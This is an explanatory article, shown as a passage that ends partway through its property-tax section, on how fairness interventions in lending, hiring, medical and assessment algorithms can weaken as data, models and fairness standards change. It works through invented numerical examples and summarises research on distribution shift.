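# Why fairness fixes to algorithms stop working over time

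## What a fairness intervention does and why it might not last

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people, such as women and men, on equal terms. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to shortlist applicants, and some American courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. If a model serves one group worse than another, its owner can attempt a fairness intervention, which is a change to the training data, the model or the decision rule meant to reduce the disparity. The owner typically measures the disparity before and after the change, finds that it has shrunk, and puts the system to use.

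Most of the early research did not address whether the disparity stays small. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that researchers have evaluated most fairness methods on the strong assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) likewise find in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* that most approaches rely on a single snapshot and often assume a constant environment. The claim that fairness fixes wear off challenges that assumption, because data, models and people's ideas of what is fair all change while the fix stays the same.

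### Measuring a disparity

Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. A model gives each applicant a score, which is an estimated probability of repaying, and to keep the arithmetic short there are only three scores. In group A, 640 people score 0.9, 120 score 0.6 and 240 score 0.3. In group B the numbers are 400, 200 and 400. Suppose the scores are accurate in both groups, so that 90% of the people with a score of 0.9 really would repay, whichever group they belong to, and so on down. This property is calibration. It follows that 720 people in group A would repay and 600 in group B. (A real lender never learns what the people it turned away would have done, which makes some of these quantities hard to measure.)

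At first the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9. Later it lowers the cut-off for group B to 0.6.

| | Group A, cut-off 0.9 | Group B, cut-off 0.9 | Group B, cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants approved | 64% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of would-be repayers approved | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 23% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% | 80% |
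| Impact ratio (approval rate relative to group A) | – | 0.63 | 0.94 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Under the single cut-off, the lender's approval rates differ by 24 percentage points, which is its fairness gap on this measure. The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction. Its usual warning level of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe this rule as a weaker relative of demographic parity. For a lender, 0.8 is only a rule of thumb, since the four-fifths rule is an employment guideline that US credit law does not adopt, as Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*.

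Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they saw two faults in demographic parity. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval rates matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would violate it. A stricter version from the same paper, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default.

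With the lower cut-off for group B, 80% of repayers in each group get a loan, so the lender achieves equal opportunity. It still misses demographic parity, because group B's approval rate is 4 points below group A's, and an approved applicant from group B is now less likely to repay than one from group A. If the lender closes the 4-point gap by approving 40 more people from group B's lowest band, 12 of them repay. The share of group B's repayers who get a loan then rises to 82%, while group A's stays at 80%, so equal opportunity no longer holds.

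Better arithmetic would not rescue the lender. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that ties the measures together. In the terms of the lending example it reads:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the share of a group that would repay, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of approved applicants who repay, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of repayers approved, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of defaulters approved. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their FPRs must differ. With a PPV of 90% and a TPR of 80% in both groups, the lender would approve 23% of group A's defaulters and 13% of group B's.

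Chouldechova wrote during a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when the rates differ that much, a score that passes the vendor's test must show some imbalance on ProPublica's.

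Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A model can be calibrated within each group and also give repayers the same average score across groups, and defaulters the same average score across groups, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same repayment rate. Even approximate fairness requires one of those conditions to hold approximately. Anyone who intervenes therefore has to choose a measure, and how much they give up on the others depends on the gap between the groups' repayment rates, which reflects the economy as much as the lender.

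### Three places to intervene

Pre-processing changes the data before training. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes one such method, reweighing, which gives each past case a weight. The weight is the frequency that the case's combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the combination's actual frequency. In the paper's example, five of ten job applicants are women, and six of the ten are successful. If sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Unsuccessful women get 0.67, successful men 0.75 and unsuccessful men 2. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the weighted data, in which sex and success have no association.

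Deleting the column for sex is no substitute, because other columns contain much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders used a decision tree to predict high income from US census data. The gap between men and women in its predictions was 16.48 points with the column and 16.65 points without it. A related method, which duplicates or drops borderline cases, reduced the gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

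Reweighing takes the group and outcome shares in the historical records as given and calculates its weights only from them. Kamiran and Calders also explicitly assume that the finished model should accept about the same overall share of people as the records show. They don't guarantee anything about the model's predictions, but they expect that a model trained on balanced data is likely to be more balanced.

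In-processing builds the fairness requirement into training. Agarwal and colleagues look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that meet a limit on the fairness gap. Their algorithm attaches a penalty to each fairness constraint, then alternates between raising the penalties on constraints the current classifier violates and retraining with each possible mistake weighted according to the penalties. It stops when neither step gains more than a small set amount, and the result is a random mixture of the classifiers it produced. The lender need not know an applicant's group when making a decision, which helps where the law or the data make it hard to use that information.

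This method assumes a fixed distribution. It defines a classifier as satisfying demographic parity "under a distribution" of features, groups and outcomes. Nobody knows the true distribution, so Agarwal and colleagues enforce the constraint on a training sample and add some slack for sampling error. The slack accounts for random differences between samples from the same population, but not for changes in the population over time.

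Post-processing adjusts the decisions without changing the model, as the lender did when it lowered group B's cut-off. Hardt and colleagues' method needs the joint distribution of score, group and outcome to find the right cut-offs. After that, each decision needs only the applicant's score and group, though equalized odds can also require a coin toss between two cut-offs for some applicants. The method therefore treats as fixed the model, how many people in each group have each score, and how often they repay. Of the three kinds of intervention, this one looks the most exposed to a change of model, because a cut-off of 0.6 is meaningful only in relation to the scores it is applied to.

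Setting group-specific cut-offs on a trained model's scores takes the least compute and, by one large test, works best. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and found that applying such cut-offs to the most accurate model matched or beat every pre-processing and in-processing method they tested, at every level of disparity. However, their main data come from a single year of a US census survey, with training and test cases drawn from the same files. The ranking therefore holds for a population that doesn't change, and there is no reason to assume that the best method under those conditions also keeps its effect longest.

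A fairness adjustment can increase disparity as soon as it is applied. Narla tested group-specific cut-offs in eight evaluations covering lending, criminal justice, health and other fields. The cut-offs reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the approval gap had exceeded 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap had been under 0.05. The five failures among the large gaps went away when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the cut-offs on separate data. The increases among the small gaps matter more for whether a fix lasts, because a population can move from a large gap to a small one while the adjustment stays in place.

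### Why a fairness result can expire

A fairness result applies to a particular combination of model, population and standard. Saying only that the lender is fair is therefore incomplete. The lender achieved equal opportunity with this scoring model and these cut-offs, among these 2,000 applicants.

An auditor measures that combination at one date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an audit as an attempt to control drift by describing the system at one point in time and holding the system to that description. Any of the three can change after that date, but the auditor's report will still give the old figures.

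A fairness fix can fail when the population changes. If 100 people in group B drop from the middle score to the lowest, perhaps because a local employer closed, and the lender keeps the same model and cut-offs, group B's approval rate falls from 60% to 50%. The impact ratio drops from 0.94 to 0.78, and equal opportunity fails by about 6 points. The fix can also fail when group B's scores improve. If they come to match group A's, the special cut-off approves 76% of group B and 64% of group A, so the lender now favours group B.

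The model can change when it is retrained or when an outside provider alters or replaces it. If a new version gives 0.55 to the people who used to score 0.6, the cut-off at 0.6 excludes them all and the original gap returns in full.

The standard of fairness can also change. The adjusted lender passes a test of equal opportunity but fails a test of demographic parity on the same applicants. If a regulator or the public came to prefer demographic parity, the lender would go from fair to unfair without changing any of its decisions. Chouldechova warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The conflict between the measures is one reason to accept the stronger thesis that no one-off intervention can settle whether an algorithm is fair.

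This shows that a fairness result can expire. How often and how fast that happens has to be measured, and some of the most direct evidence points against decay. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports tests of fairness interventions on US census data, using models trained on 2014 data and tested on data from each year up to 2018. Fairness held up better than accuracy over those years, for both the adjusted models and the unadjusted one. Moving a model from one state to another gave unpredictable results. Four years of one survey cannot settle the question for lending or hiring, but they do show that decay is not automatic.

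### Drift and decay

Fairness drift, a term from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), means any change in a fairness gap after deployment, in either direction. Decay is drift that undoes what an intervention achieved.

Outcomes do sometimes drift towards parity. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) records a gender gap in shortlisting at a public employment agency that shrank from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points over five years. The agency was also shortlisting fewer people overall, which makes the smaller gap harder to interpret. If two groups' rates fall from 20% and 10% to 10% and 5%, the gap halves but the impact ratio stays at 0.5. To show drift, an investigator needs the same measure at several dates, enough people in each group to rule out chance, and preferably both the difference and the ratio.

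Showing decay takes more evidence, because the investigator must also know what the gap would have been without the intervention. In the lender example, after 100 people in group B slip from the middle score to the lowest, the approval gap is 14 points. Under the old single cut-off it would have been 24, as it was at the start. The intervention used to remove 20 points and now removes 10, so it has decayed. If the 100 people had instead fallen from the top score to the lowest, the gap would also be 14 points, but without the lower cut-off it would have been 34. The intervention would still remove 20 points, so the gap would have grown for a reason other than decay. An auditor who measured only the current gap could not tell these two cases apart, even though they need different remedies.

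A lender that adjusts its cut-offs can easily work out what it would have decided without the adjustment by applying the old rule to the new scores. For other interventions, investigators need a comparison group. Cook County, Illinois, introduced a new property valuation algorithm one region at a time, and Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, used the regions that did not yet have it to estimate what would have happened without it.

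Few studies meet this test for a fairness intervention. Davis and colleagues followed surgical risk models that nobody had adjusted for fairness, so their results are evidence about drift and only indirectly about decay. Narla started with adjusted models but simulated the relapse by moving each one 60% of the way back to its original gap, rather than observing drift in a system in use.

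## How changes in the data undo a fairness fix

Whether a change in the population undoes a fairness fix depends on what changed and which measure of fairness the fix targets. A change can cause an algorithm to violate demographic parity without affecting equal opportunity, or the reverse.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the features a model uses, such as income and credit history, Y the outcome (1 for people who would repay, 0 for people who would default), and G a person's group. A distribution shift is any difference between the people in the builder's data and the people the model is later used on. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift and label shift separately for each group, and concept shift can be defined the same way.

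- Under covariate shift, P(X | G) changes while P(Y | X, G) stays the same. Group B's applicants might become poorer, although an applicant with a given income and history is as likely to repay as before.
- Under label shift, P(Y | G) changes while P(X | Y, G) stays the same. Fewer people in group B would repay, but those who would still look like the repayers of earlier years.
- Under concept shift, P(Y | X, G) changes. An income that used to cover the repayments no longer does, perhaps because rents have risen.

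The definitions treat each group separately because a fairness gap changes when the groups change by different amounts. If a recession halves repayment in group B but doesn't affect repayment in group A, the shift is severe for group B but moderate for the population as a whole.

In the lending example, group B's cut-off is now 0.6. When 100 people fell from the middle score to the lowest, that was a covariate shift, provided the scores stayed accurate.

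A concept shift changes how often people with a given score repay. Suppose the applications stay the same, but people in group B with a score of 0.6 start repaying only 30% of the time. The lender still approves the same people, so the approval rates don't change. But the share of group B's repayers who get a loan drops from 80% to 78%, and the share of its approved borrowers who repay drops from 80% to 70%. The lender can't detect this from the applications and finds out when the loans go bad.

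Researchers also study demographic shift, in which the sizes of groups change but the makeup of each group stays the same. A change in the sizes of two groups can't by itself change the gap between their rates, because each rate is calculated within one group. The gap can change if the population shifts in some other characteristic, such as sex. For example, if a bank compares approval rates by race and the proportion of women among its applicants rises, each race's rate may change by a different amount.

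| Change | What stays the same in each group | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Chance of repaying, given the features | Can break | Can break |
| Label shift | Features, given the outcome | Can break | Holds |
| Concept shift alone | Features | Holds | Can break |
| Sizes of the compared groups alone | Everything | Holds | Holds |

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule behind the table. The gap in demographic parity stays the same on new data if the distribution of the model's inputs within each group hasn't changed. The gap in equalized odds stays the same if the distribution of inputs hasn't changed among people who share both a group and an outcome, which is the label-shift condition.

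### From a fall in qualification to a broken fix

The label-shift row is the least obvious one, and simple arithmetic explains it. Let p be the share of a group that qualifies. Qualified people whom the model recognises make up TPR × p of the group, and unqualified people whom it lets through make up FPR × (1 − p). Together they give the selection rate:

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose that after a fairness fix, a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in each of two groups, and that half of each group qualifies. The model selects 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 of each group. Demographic parity and equalized odds both hold, which is possible here because the groups qualify at the same rate.

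Now p falls to 0.3 in one group, but the characteristics of the qualified and unqualified people in it stay the same. The model selects 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 of that group. The impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the usual warning level. The model has not changed, but the group has fewer qualified people. Precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, also falls in that group from 80% to 63%. Equal opportunity still holds, since a qualified person in either group has an 80% chance of selection. Whether the fix has failed therefore depends on whether the goal is equal opportunity or equal outcomes.

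Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove in general that under label shift, each point of change in p moves the selection rate by TPR − FPR points, which is 0.6 in the example. The selection rate therefore shifts more for a model that separates qualified from unqualified people well than for a poor one. They also show that a single model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if the model is useless in both groups, with TPR equal to FPR, or the change in p multiplied by TPR − FPR is the same in each group. In the example, p would have to fall by the same number of points in both groups. When Asiaee and Aryan simulated increasingly large label shifts, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the demographic parity gap grew from near zero to more than 0.2.

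Equal opportunity can also fail when the makeup of the qualified people changes. Suppose that, among qualified people in the affected group, the model has a TPR of 0.9 for those with a long credit history and 0.6 for those without one. At first two-thirds have a long history, so the group's TPR is 0.8. If that share falls to one-third, the group's TPR drops to 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.7, even though the model treats each type of applicant as it did before. The groups' TPRs now differ by 10 points, so equal opportunity no longer holds. The affected group's selection rate also falls further, to 0.35, and the impact ratio is 0.70.

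Chen and colleagues measured how far each variable shifted in 1.6 million records from a US census survey, covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. Within a state over time, the outcome (an income above $50,000) scored 0.1 and every feature scored below 0.01, which is closer to label shift. Between states, the features shifted instead, with race scoring 0.255 and the outcome about 0.0001. This may partly explain why, in the *Retiring Adult* tests on the same survey, fairness held up over the years but behaved unpredictably between states. However, label shift protects only fairness measures based on error rates.

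### Fairness fixes on later data

In *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) ran a broad test of how covariate shift affects fairness interventions, using five datasets, three of which include dates.

| Dataset | Records | Groups compared | Where the drift comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| University course NWF | 1,427 | Citizenship | Early years, the years just before COVID-19, and 2020 |
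| University course ITF | 1,246 | Citizenship | The same periods |
| Bank account fraud | 319,672 | Age | Synthetic records based on eight months of real data |
| Adult (US incomes) | 45,063 | Gender | Artificial changes to the main features |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | Artificial changes to the main features |

In the university data, the models use students' activity on an online learning platform to predict who will pass. The baselines were four ordinary learning algorithms: logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees (XGBoost) and support vector machines. The researchers compared these with seven fairness algorithms. Three alter the training data: suppression, which drops features tied to the protected attribute; reweighing; and the disparate impact remover, which edits the features so that the groups' distributions match. Two work during training. The prejudice remover penalises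 dependence between predictions and group, and adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second one that tries to guess the group. The last two, equalized odds and calibrated equalized odds, adjust a finished model's output. The researchers paired the fixes with the baselines where possible, which gave 22 adjusted models, and scored these on ten fairness measures and three measures of predictive performance.

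They trained and tested each model 200 times on different splits of the earliest data to reproduce the result of a one-off check. They then trained each model on 200 resamples of the same data and tested it on the two later periods.

The researchers measured drift with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions with their average and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They treated 0.1 or more as significant, a convention taken from a company that sells drift monitoring. They also calculated differential drift, which is how much more one group's data have moved than the other's. For each of the six most important features, they measured the distance separately in each group and subtracted one group's figure from the other's, then averaged the differences across the features.

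None of the seven fixes held up across all datasets and measures. In the NWF course, important features such as the last login and quiz activity drifted far past the threshold, and differential drift reached 0.2. Boosted trees trained on that course's data, processed by the disparate impact remover, showed gaps of up to 0.28 between groups in how often a negative prediction was right. In the bank data, the features hardly drifted, differential drift peaked at about 0.03, and the models showed little unfairness. The prejudice remover kept a nearly perfect equalized odds score on the bank data in all three periods.

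The ranking of the fixes also changed. In the ITF course, the combination of disparate impact remover and boosted trees was the least fair by demographic parity of the models compared, both in the early data and just before the pandemic. In 2020 it was the fairest, so a university that chose its model by an early test would have rejected it.

Deho and colleagues conclude that neither the size nor the direction of drift predicts the size or direction of the unfairness. In the NWF course, a differential drift of 0.15 came with an error-rate gap of 0.06 against the less privileged group, while one of 0.20 came with a gap of 0.07 in that group's favour. The equalized odds gap was 0.05 with the larger drift and 0.07 with the smaller one.

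The evidence for this conclusion is paired examples like these, with no correlation coefficient, and differences of one or two points mean little in a course with only 1,427 students over six years. Deho and colleagues also find that large drift in important features, combined with a large difference between groups, tends to bring more unfairness. Both findings can hold if drift is a rough warning of unfairness and not a measure of it. Comparing the university course with the bank shows that a lot of drift is worse than almost none, but within the course the amount of drift did not predict how large the gap would be or whom it would hurt.

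The study is also limited as evidence of decay because Deho and colleagues assumed that the relation between features and outcomes stayed constant, which is hard to believe for students whose teaching moved online in 2020. They also saw the same irregular pattern in the unadjusted baselines. Their results therefore show that a fairness fix does not reliably protect against drift, but they do not show that adjusted models lose more fairness than unadjusted ones. They also give no average rate of loss.

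Deho and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In 2021, Castelnovo and colleagues trained three fairness algorithms on bank data and found that the algorithms no longer satisfied demographic parity a year after deployment, once the finances of certain groups had changed. In 2023, Gardner and colleagues moved ordinary models from one university to another and found almost no loss of fairness.

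### Why the size of the drift is a poor guide

The lending example shows why the irregularity occurs. Group B starts with 400 people in the top score band, 200 in the middle and 400 at the bottom, and the lender approves the top two bands. The size of a shift is the variance, across the original applicants, of each band's new share divided by its old share.

Three different shifts in group B each produce a variance of 0.075. If 100 people drop from the middle to the bottom, the approval rate falls from 60% to 50%. If 100 people drop from the top to the middle, they all remain above the cut-off and the rate stays at 60%. If 100 people rise from the bottom to the middle, the rate climbs to 70%. Group A's rate is 64% throughout, so group B ends up 14 points behind, 4 points behind or 6 points ahead. The change in the approval rate depends on how many people cross the cut-off and in which direction,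 and a distance between distributions doesn't measure either.

Accuracy is also an unreliable warning sign, because a small drop in accuracy can accompany a large loss of parity. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues generated 2,000 loan records in which income alone determined who should get a loan and age was unrelated to income. They then made older applicants poorer and made age itself count against them, a mixture of covariate and concept shift. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% to 91.5%, while the ratio of the older group's approval rate to the younger group's fell from 1.11 to 0.50. Retraining for accuracy alone restored the accuracy but lowered the ratio further, to 0.32. The data were artificial, and the model had no fairness fix.

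### How much fairness a bounded shift can cost

Although the size of a shift doesn't determine the new gap, it does limit it. Chen and colleagues derive worst-case bounds for a fixed model, provided someone can say in advance how far each group's data might move. For demographic parity between groups A and B under label shift, the bound is:

new gap ≤ old gap + B_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|

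B_A and B_B are the largest changes in p that the owner thinks possible in each group. In the earlier example, where both groups have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, a limit of 20 points on each change allows a gap of up to 24 points. The gap is that large only if p rises by 20 points in one group and falls by 20 in the other. If p falls by 20 points in one group and stays the same in the other, the gap is 12 points.

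Under covariate shift, each group adds a different term, √(β × (1 − β) × V), where β is the group's original selection rate and V is the variance from the lending example. For group B, with β = 0.6 and V = 0.075, the term is 13 points. Adding the original gap of 4 points gives a ceiling of about 17 points, and the worst of the three shifts produced a gap of 14. The term is largest when β is 0.5, so the gap can grow most for groups the model originally selected about half the time.

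Label shift doesn't change the equal opportunity gap between groups, so no bound is needed. Under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues can bound the gap only given a limit on how much each group's true positive rate might change, and that limit is already much of what one wants to know.

When models trained on a state's 2014 census records were tested on its 2018 records, the label-shift bound was larger than the actual change in demographic parity but within the same order of magnitude. When models were moved between states, the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some cut-offs. These models were hypothetical classifiers with many different cut-offs, not fairness fixes in use. When covariate and label shift happen together, one can't add the two bounds without knowing the distributions in between. Neither bound therefore applies as it stands to the worked example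 above, where p fell and the mix of qualified people also changed.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, instead account for the expected shift during training. To use their family of algorithms, Shifty, the user names the attribute whose mix will change and gives either its future proportions or a range for them. The algorithm splits the training data in two and trains a candidate model on one part. It then reweights the records in the other part to estimate how unfair the candidate would be after the shift. For example, if women make up 30% of the data and the user expects 50%, a measure that covers everyone would count each woman's record 1.67 times and each man's 0.71 times.

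Shifty uses the weighted records to compute an upper limit on unfairness that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. If the user gave a range of mixes, it searches for the worst one in that range. It returns the model only if the limit is within the user's tolerance, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The guarantee comes from the test, not the training, so any method for training a fair classifier can supply the candidate, as Barrainkua and colleagues point out.

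Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult census data and on the entrance exams and grades of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. In the census test, they measured fairness between races while the proportion of men and women changed. They compared Shifty with four earlier methods, including the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues. After the shift, models from the earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits, while Shifty's did not. With enough training data, Shifty also lost no accuracy. This is direct evidence that fairness interventions can fail when the population changes, though the researchers produced the change themselves by resampling.

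Shifty's guarantee holds only if the real proportions fall within the range the user forecast, and if the joint distribution of features, outcomes and protected groups stays exactly the same within each category of the chosen attribute. It no longer holds if, for example, women's incomes change as well as their number. The confidence limit is also approximate on small datasets, because the tested version uses Student's t-test.

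### Finding out why a fix failed to transfer

Schrouff and colleagues report a fix that did harm on new data. They trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, using 17,641 patients from the general units of a Boston hospital. Its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups. They then adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across ages. On patients from the same units, the equalized odds gap fell almost to zero and the accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points.

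The cardiac units of the same hospital, with 10,442 patients, gave the opposite result. The equalized odds gap there was 0.05 without the fix and 0.16 with it, and the adjusted model's accuracy gap between ages reached 11.4 points. A separate adjustment for demographic parity also worked perfectly in the general units but slightly widened the gap in the cardiac ones. The comparison covers the same patients with and without the fix, so the fix itself made the cardiac patients' treatment less equal. However, the data shifted between units, not over time.

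To explain such failures, Schrouff and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They add a variable for the setting (general or cardiac unit, for example) and test which other variables it affects directly. For each variable, they reweight the two datasets so that its causes have the same distribution in both. If the variable still differs between the datasets, the setting affects it directly.

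In the hospital, the setting directly affected the patients' age and sex, several of their existing illnesses and their treatments. In a second case, when an ordinary model for recognising skin conditions was moved from American to Colombian patients, the largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 points. Tests showed direct changes in the patients' ages, in how common some skin conditions were at a given age and sex, and in the photographs themselves. Both cases are compound shifts, and the skin case met none of the conditions under which fairness transfers.

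The diagnosis depends on a graph that someone must draw, and a wrong graph gives wrong answers. The tests need data from the new setting, and with few patients they may miss a real change, so passing a test doesn't prove that a variable is stable. The tests also can't detect causes that nobody recorded. In the hospital, the reason for admission probably caused most of the differences, but it wasn't in the data.

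### Where shift-robust methods stand now

Recent methods need less information about the future, but they still depend on the shift having a particular form. Asiaee and Aryan's correction, from February 2026, repairs demographic parity after label shift without new outcome data. It first estimates each group's new p from recent applicants. One way is to solve the selection-rate formula for p. If the model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 and now selects 38% of a group, then p = (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

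The next step corrects the scores. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a person whose old score was 0.7 has only a 50% chance of being qualified, because qualified people have become rarer among people with the same features. Finally, the method chooses new cut-offs that equalise the selection rates.

In a simulation where two groups swapped qualification rates of 0.3 and 0.5, adaptation reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points. It also raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15, so improving one kind of fairness worsened another. Resetting the cut-offs on the new applicants, without correcting any scores, reduced the parity gap almost as much, to 0.023. On the Adult data, resampled to create label shifts, adaptation reduced the gaps from 0.149–0.216 to 0.004–0.013. Demographic parity drifts easily but is also easy to restore, because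 an owner who knows people's groups can measure selection rates without waiting for outcomes.

Unlike Shifty, the method in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) doesn't require the user to forecast the future mix of groups. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%. The size of that drop equals the demographic parity gap, so a model whose overall rate hardly changes with the mix is fair by that measure. The method trains models on data reweighted to many different mixes, then combines them so that the overall rate stays near a chosen target across a range of mixes.

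They trained it on California's census records and tested it on 11 other states with different racial compositions. In every state, its selection rate stayed closer to the target than the rates of two established fairness methods, which fell below the target where more residents were white. The rate still varied, because the states differ in more than their racial mix. On the Adult data with demographic parity, it also lost more accuracy than the competing methods. The guarantee assumes that people within each group stay the same. Under that assumption the gap between the groups could not have moved anyway, so the guarantee adds protection only for the overall selection rate.

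Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that every method needs assumptions of this sort. Any training dataset fits several conflicting causal explanations, and a fix that is right under one can be wrong under another. They also examine fair representation learning, a family of fixes that removes information about the group from a model's internal description of an image. They prove that if the future data match the training data, removing anything an ordinary model would have used also loses something useful for the prediction. Such a fix can help only if the bias in the training data is absent later, and it lowers accuracy if that change never comes.

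In the worked example, the model selected 35% of the affected group after the mix of qualified people changed. Asiaee and Aryan's method assumes label shift, which does not hold here, so it would estimate that p had fallen to 0.25, when the true figure is 0.30. It would also keep using a TPR of 0.8 for both groups and wrongly indicate that equal opportunity still held, although qualified people in one group now had a 70% chance of selection. Correcting these errors would require the outcomes of recent applicants, including some whom the model rejected.

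## Fairness tracked over years in property tax and hiring

Most of the tests described so far used resampled data or moved a model from one place to another. Far fewer studies have measured a system in daily use the same way for several years. One in medicine followed surgical risk models for eleven years. Outside medicine, such records exist for property tax in Illinois, job placement in Barcelona and housing advertisements on Meta's platforms. The tax and advertising records cover deliberate attempts to reduce a disparity, while the Barcelona record covers an ordinary recruitment system with no documented fairness intervention.

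### How a property tax can be unfair

In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the county assessor estimates what each home is worth, and the owner's tax bill is proportional to that estimate. The assessment ratio is the estimate divided by the home's sale price. If every home had the same ratio, all owners would pay tax at the same rate, even if the estimates were all 10% too low. Assessments are regressive when cheaper homes have higher ratios, because their owners then pay a higher tax rate on their homes' actual value.

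Liu measures regressivity with a slope:

ln(assessed value / sale price) = a + b × ln(sale price)

When b is zero, the ratio doesn't depend on the price. When b is −0.43, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 26% lower.

Even perfect valuations would produce a negative slope, because a sale price reflects the circumstances of the sale, such as an eager buyer, as well as the home's value. A home that sells for an unusually high price looks both expensive and under-assessed, and the reverse is true of one that sells for an unusually low price. Part of any negative slope is therefore an artefact, so changes in b are more informative than its level.

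Until 2018 the county valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then made undocumented manual adjustments. A 2017 investigation by the Chicago Tribune and ProPublica Illinois showed that the results were strongly regressive. A new assessor took office in December 2018 and replaced the old system with a machine-learning model (gradient-boosted trees) trained on richer data about homes and their surroundings. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so it first used the new model in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023.

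Most of this was a general modernisation, but the 2021 version included a fairness intervention in the strict sense. The assessor's office sorted similar homes in each township into fifths by predicted value. Where a fifth had enough recent sales, the office shifted every prediction in that fifth by the median gap between sale price and prediction, up to a limit of 40%. The office described this step as a way to prevent regressivity, and dropped it from 2022 onward. Chicago's 2024 values, which the model produced without it, kept about 70% of the improvement. A large gain is therefore possible without the step, although how much the step contributed to the 2021 gain is unknown.

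### What the reform did in Chicago

Chicago's slope might have changed in 2021 for other reasons, such as the pandemic housing market. Liu therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the suburbs still without the model from the change in Chicago. Here the quantity compared is the slope:

effect = (change in Chicago's slope) − (change in the suburbs' slope)

The data cover 176,567 single-family home sales from 2018 to 2022. The calculation lets the average assessment ratio differ for every township and quarter, so a general rise in assessments doesn't count as a change in regressivity. It assumes that without the reform, Chicago's slope would have moved in parallel with the suburbs', as it roughly did in the year before the reform.

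In 2020, Chicago's slope was about −0.43. The reform raised it by 0.216 on average over the next two years, which removed about half of the regressivity. The effect was 0.19 in the first quarter and 0.23 in the eighth, so it showed no sign of fading. The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19%, or $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. That would save the owner of the cheaper home about $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering that home's assessment rather than raising the other's. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win more often, but the reform had the same effect on final values after appeals.

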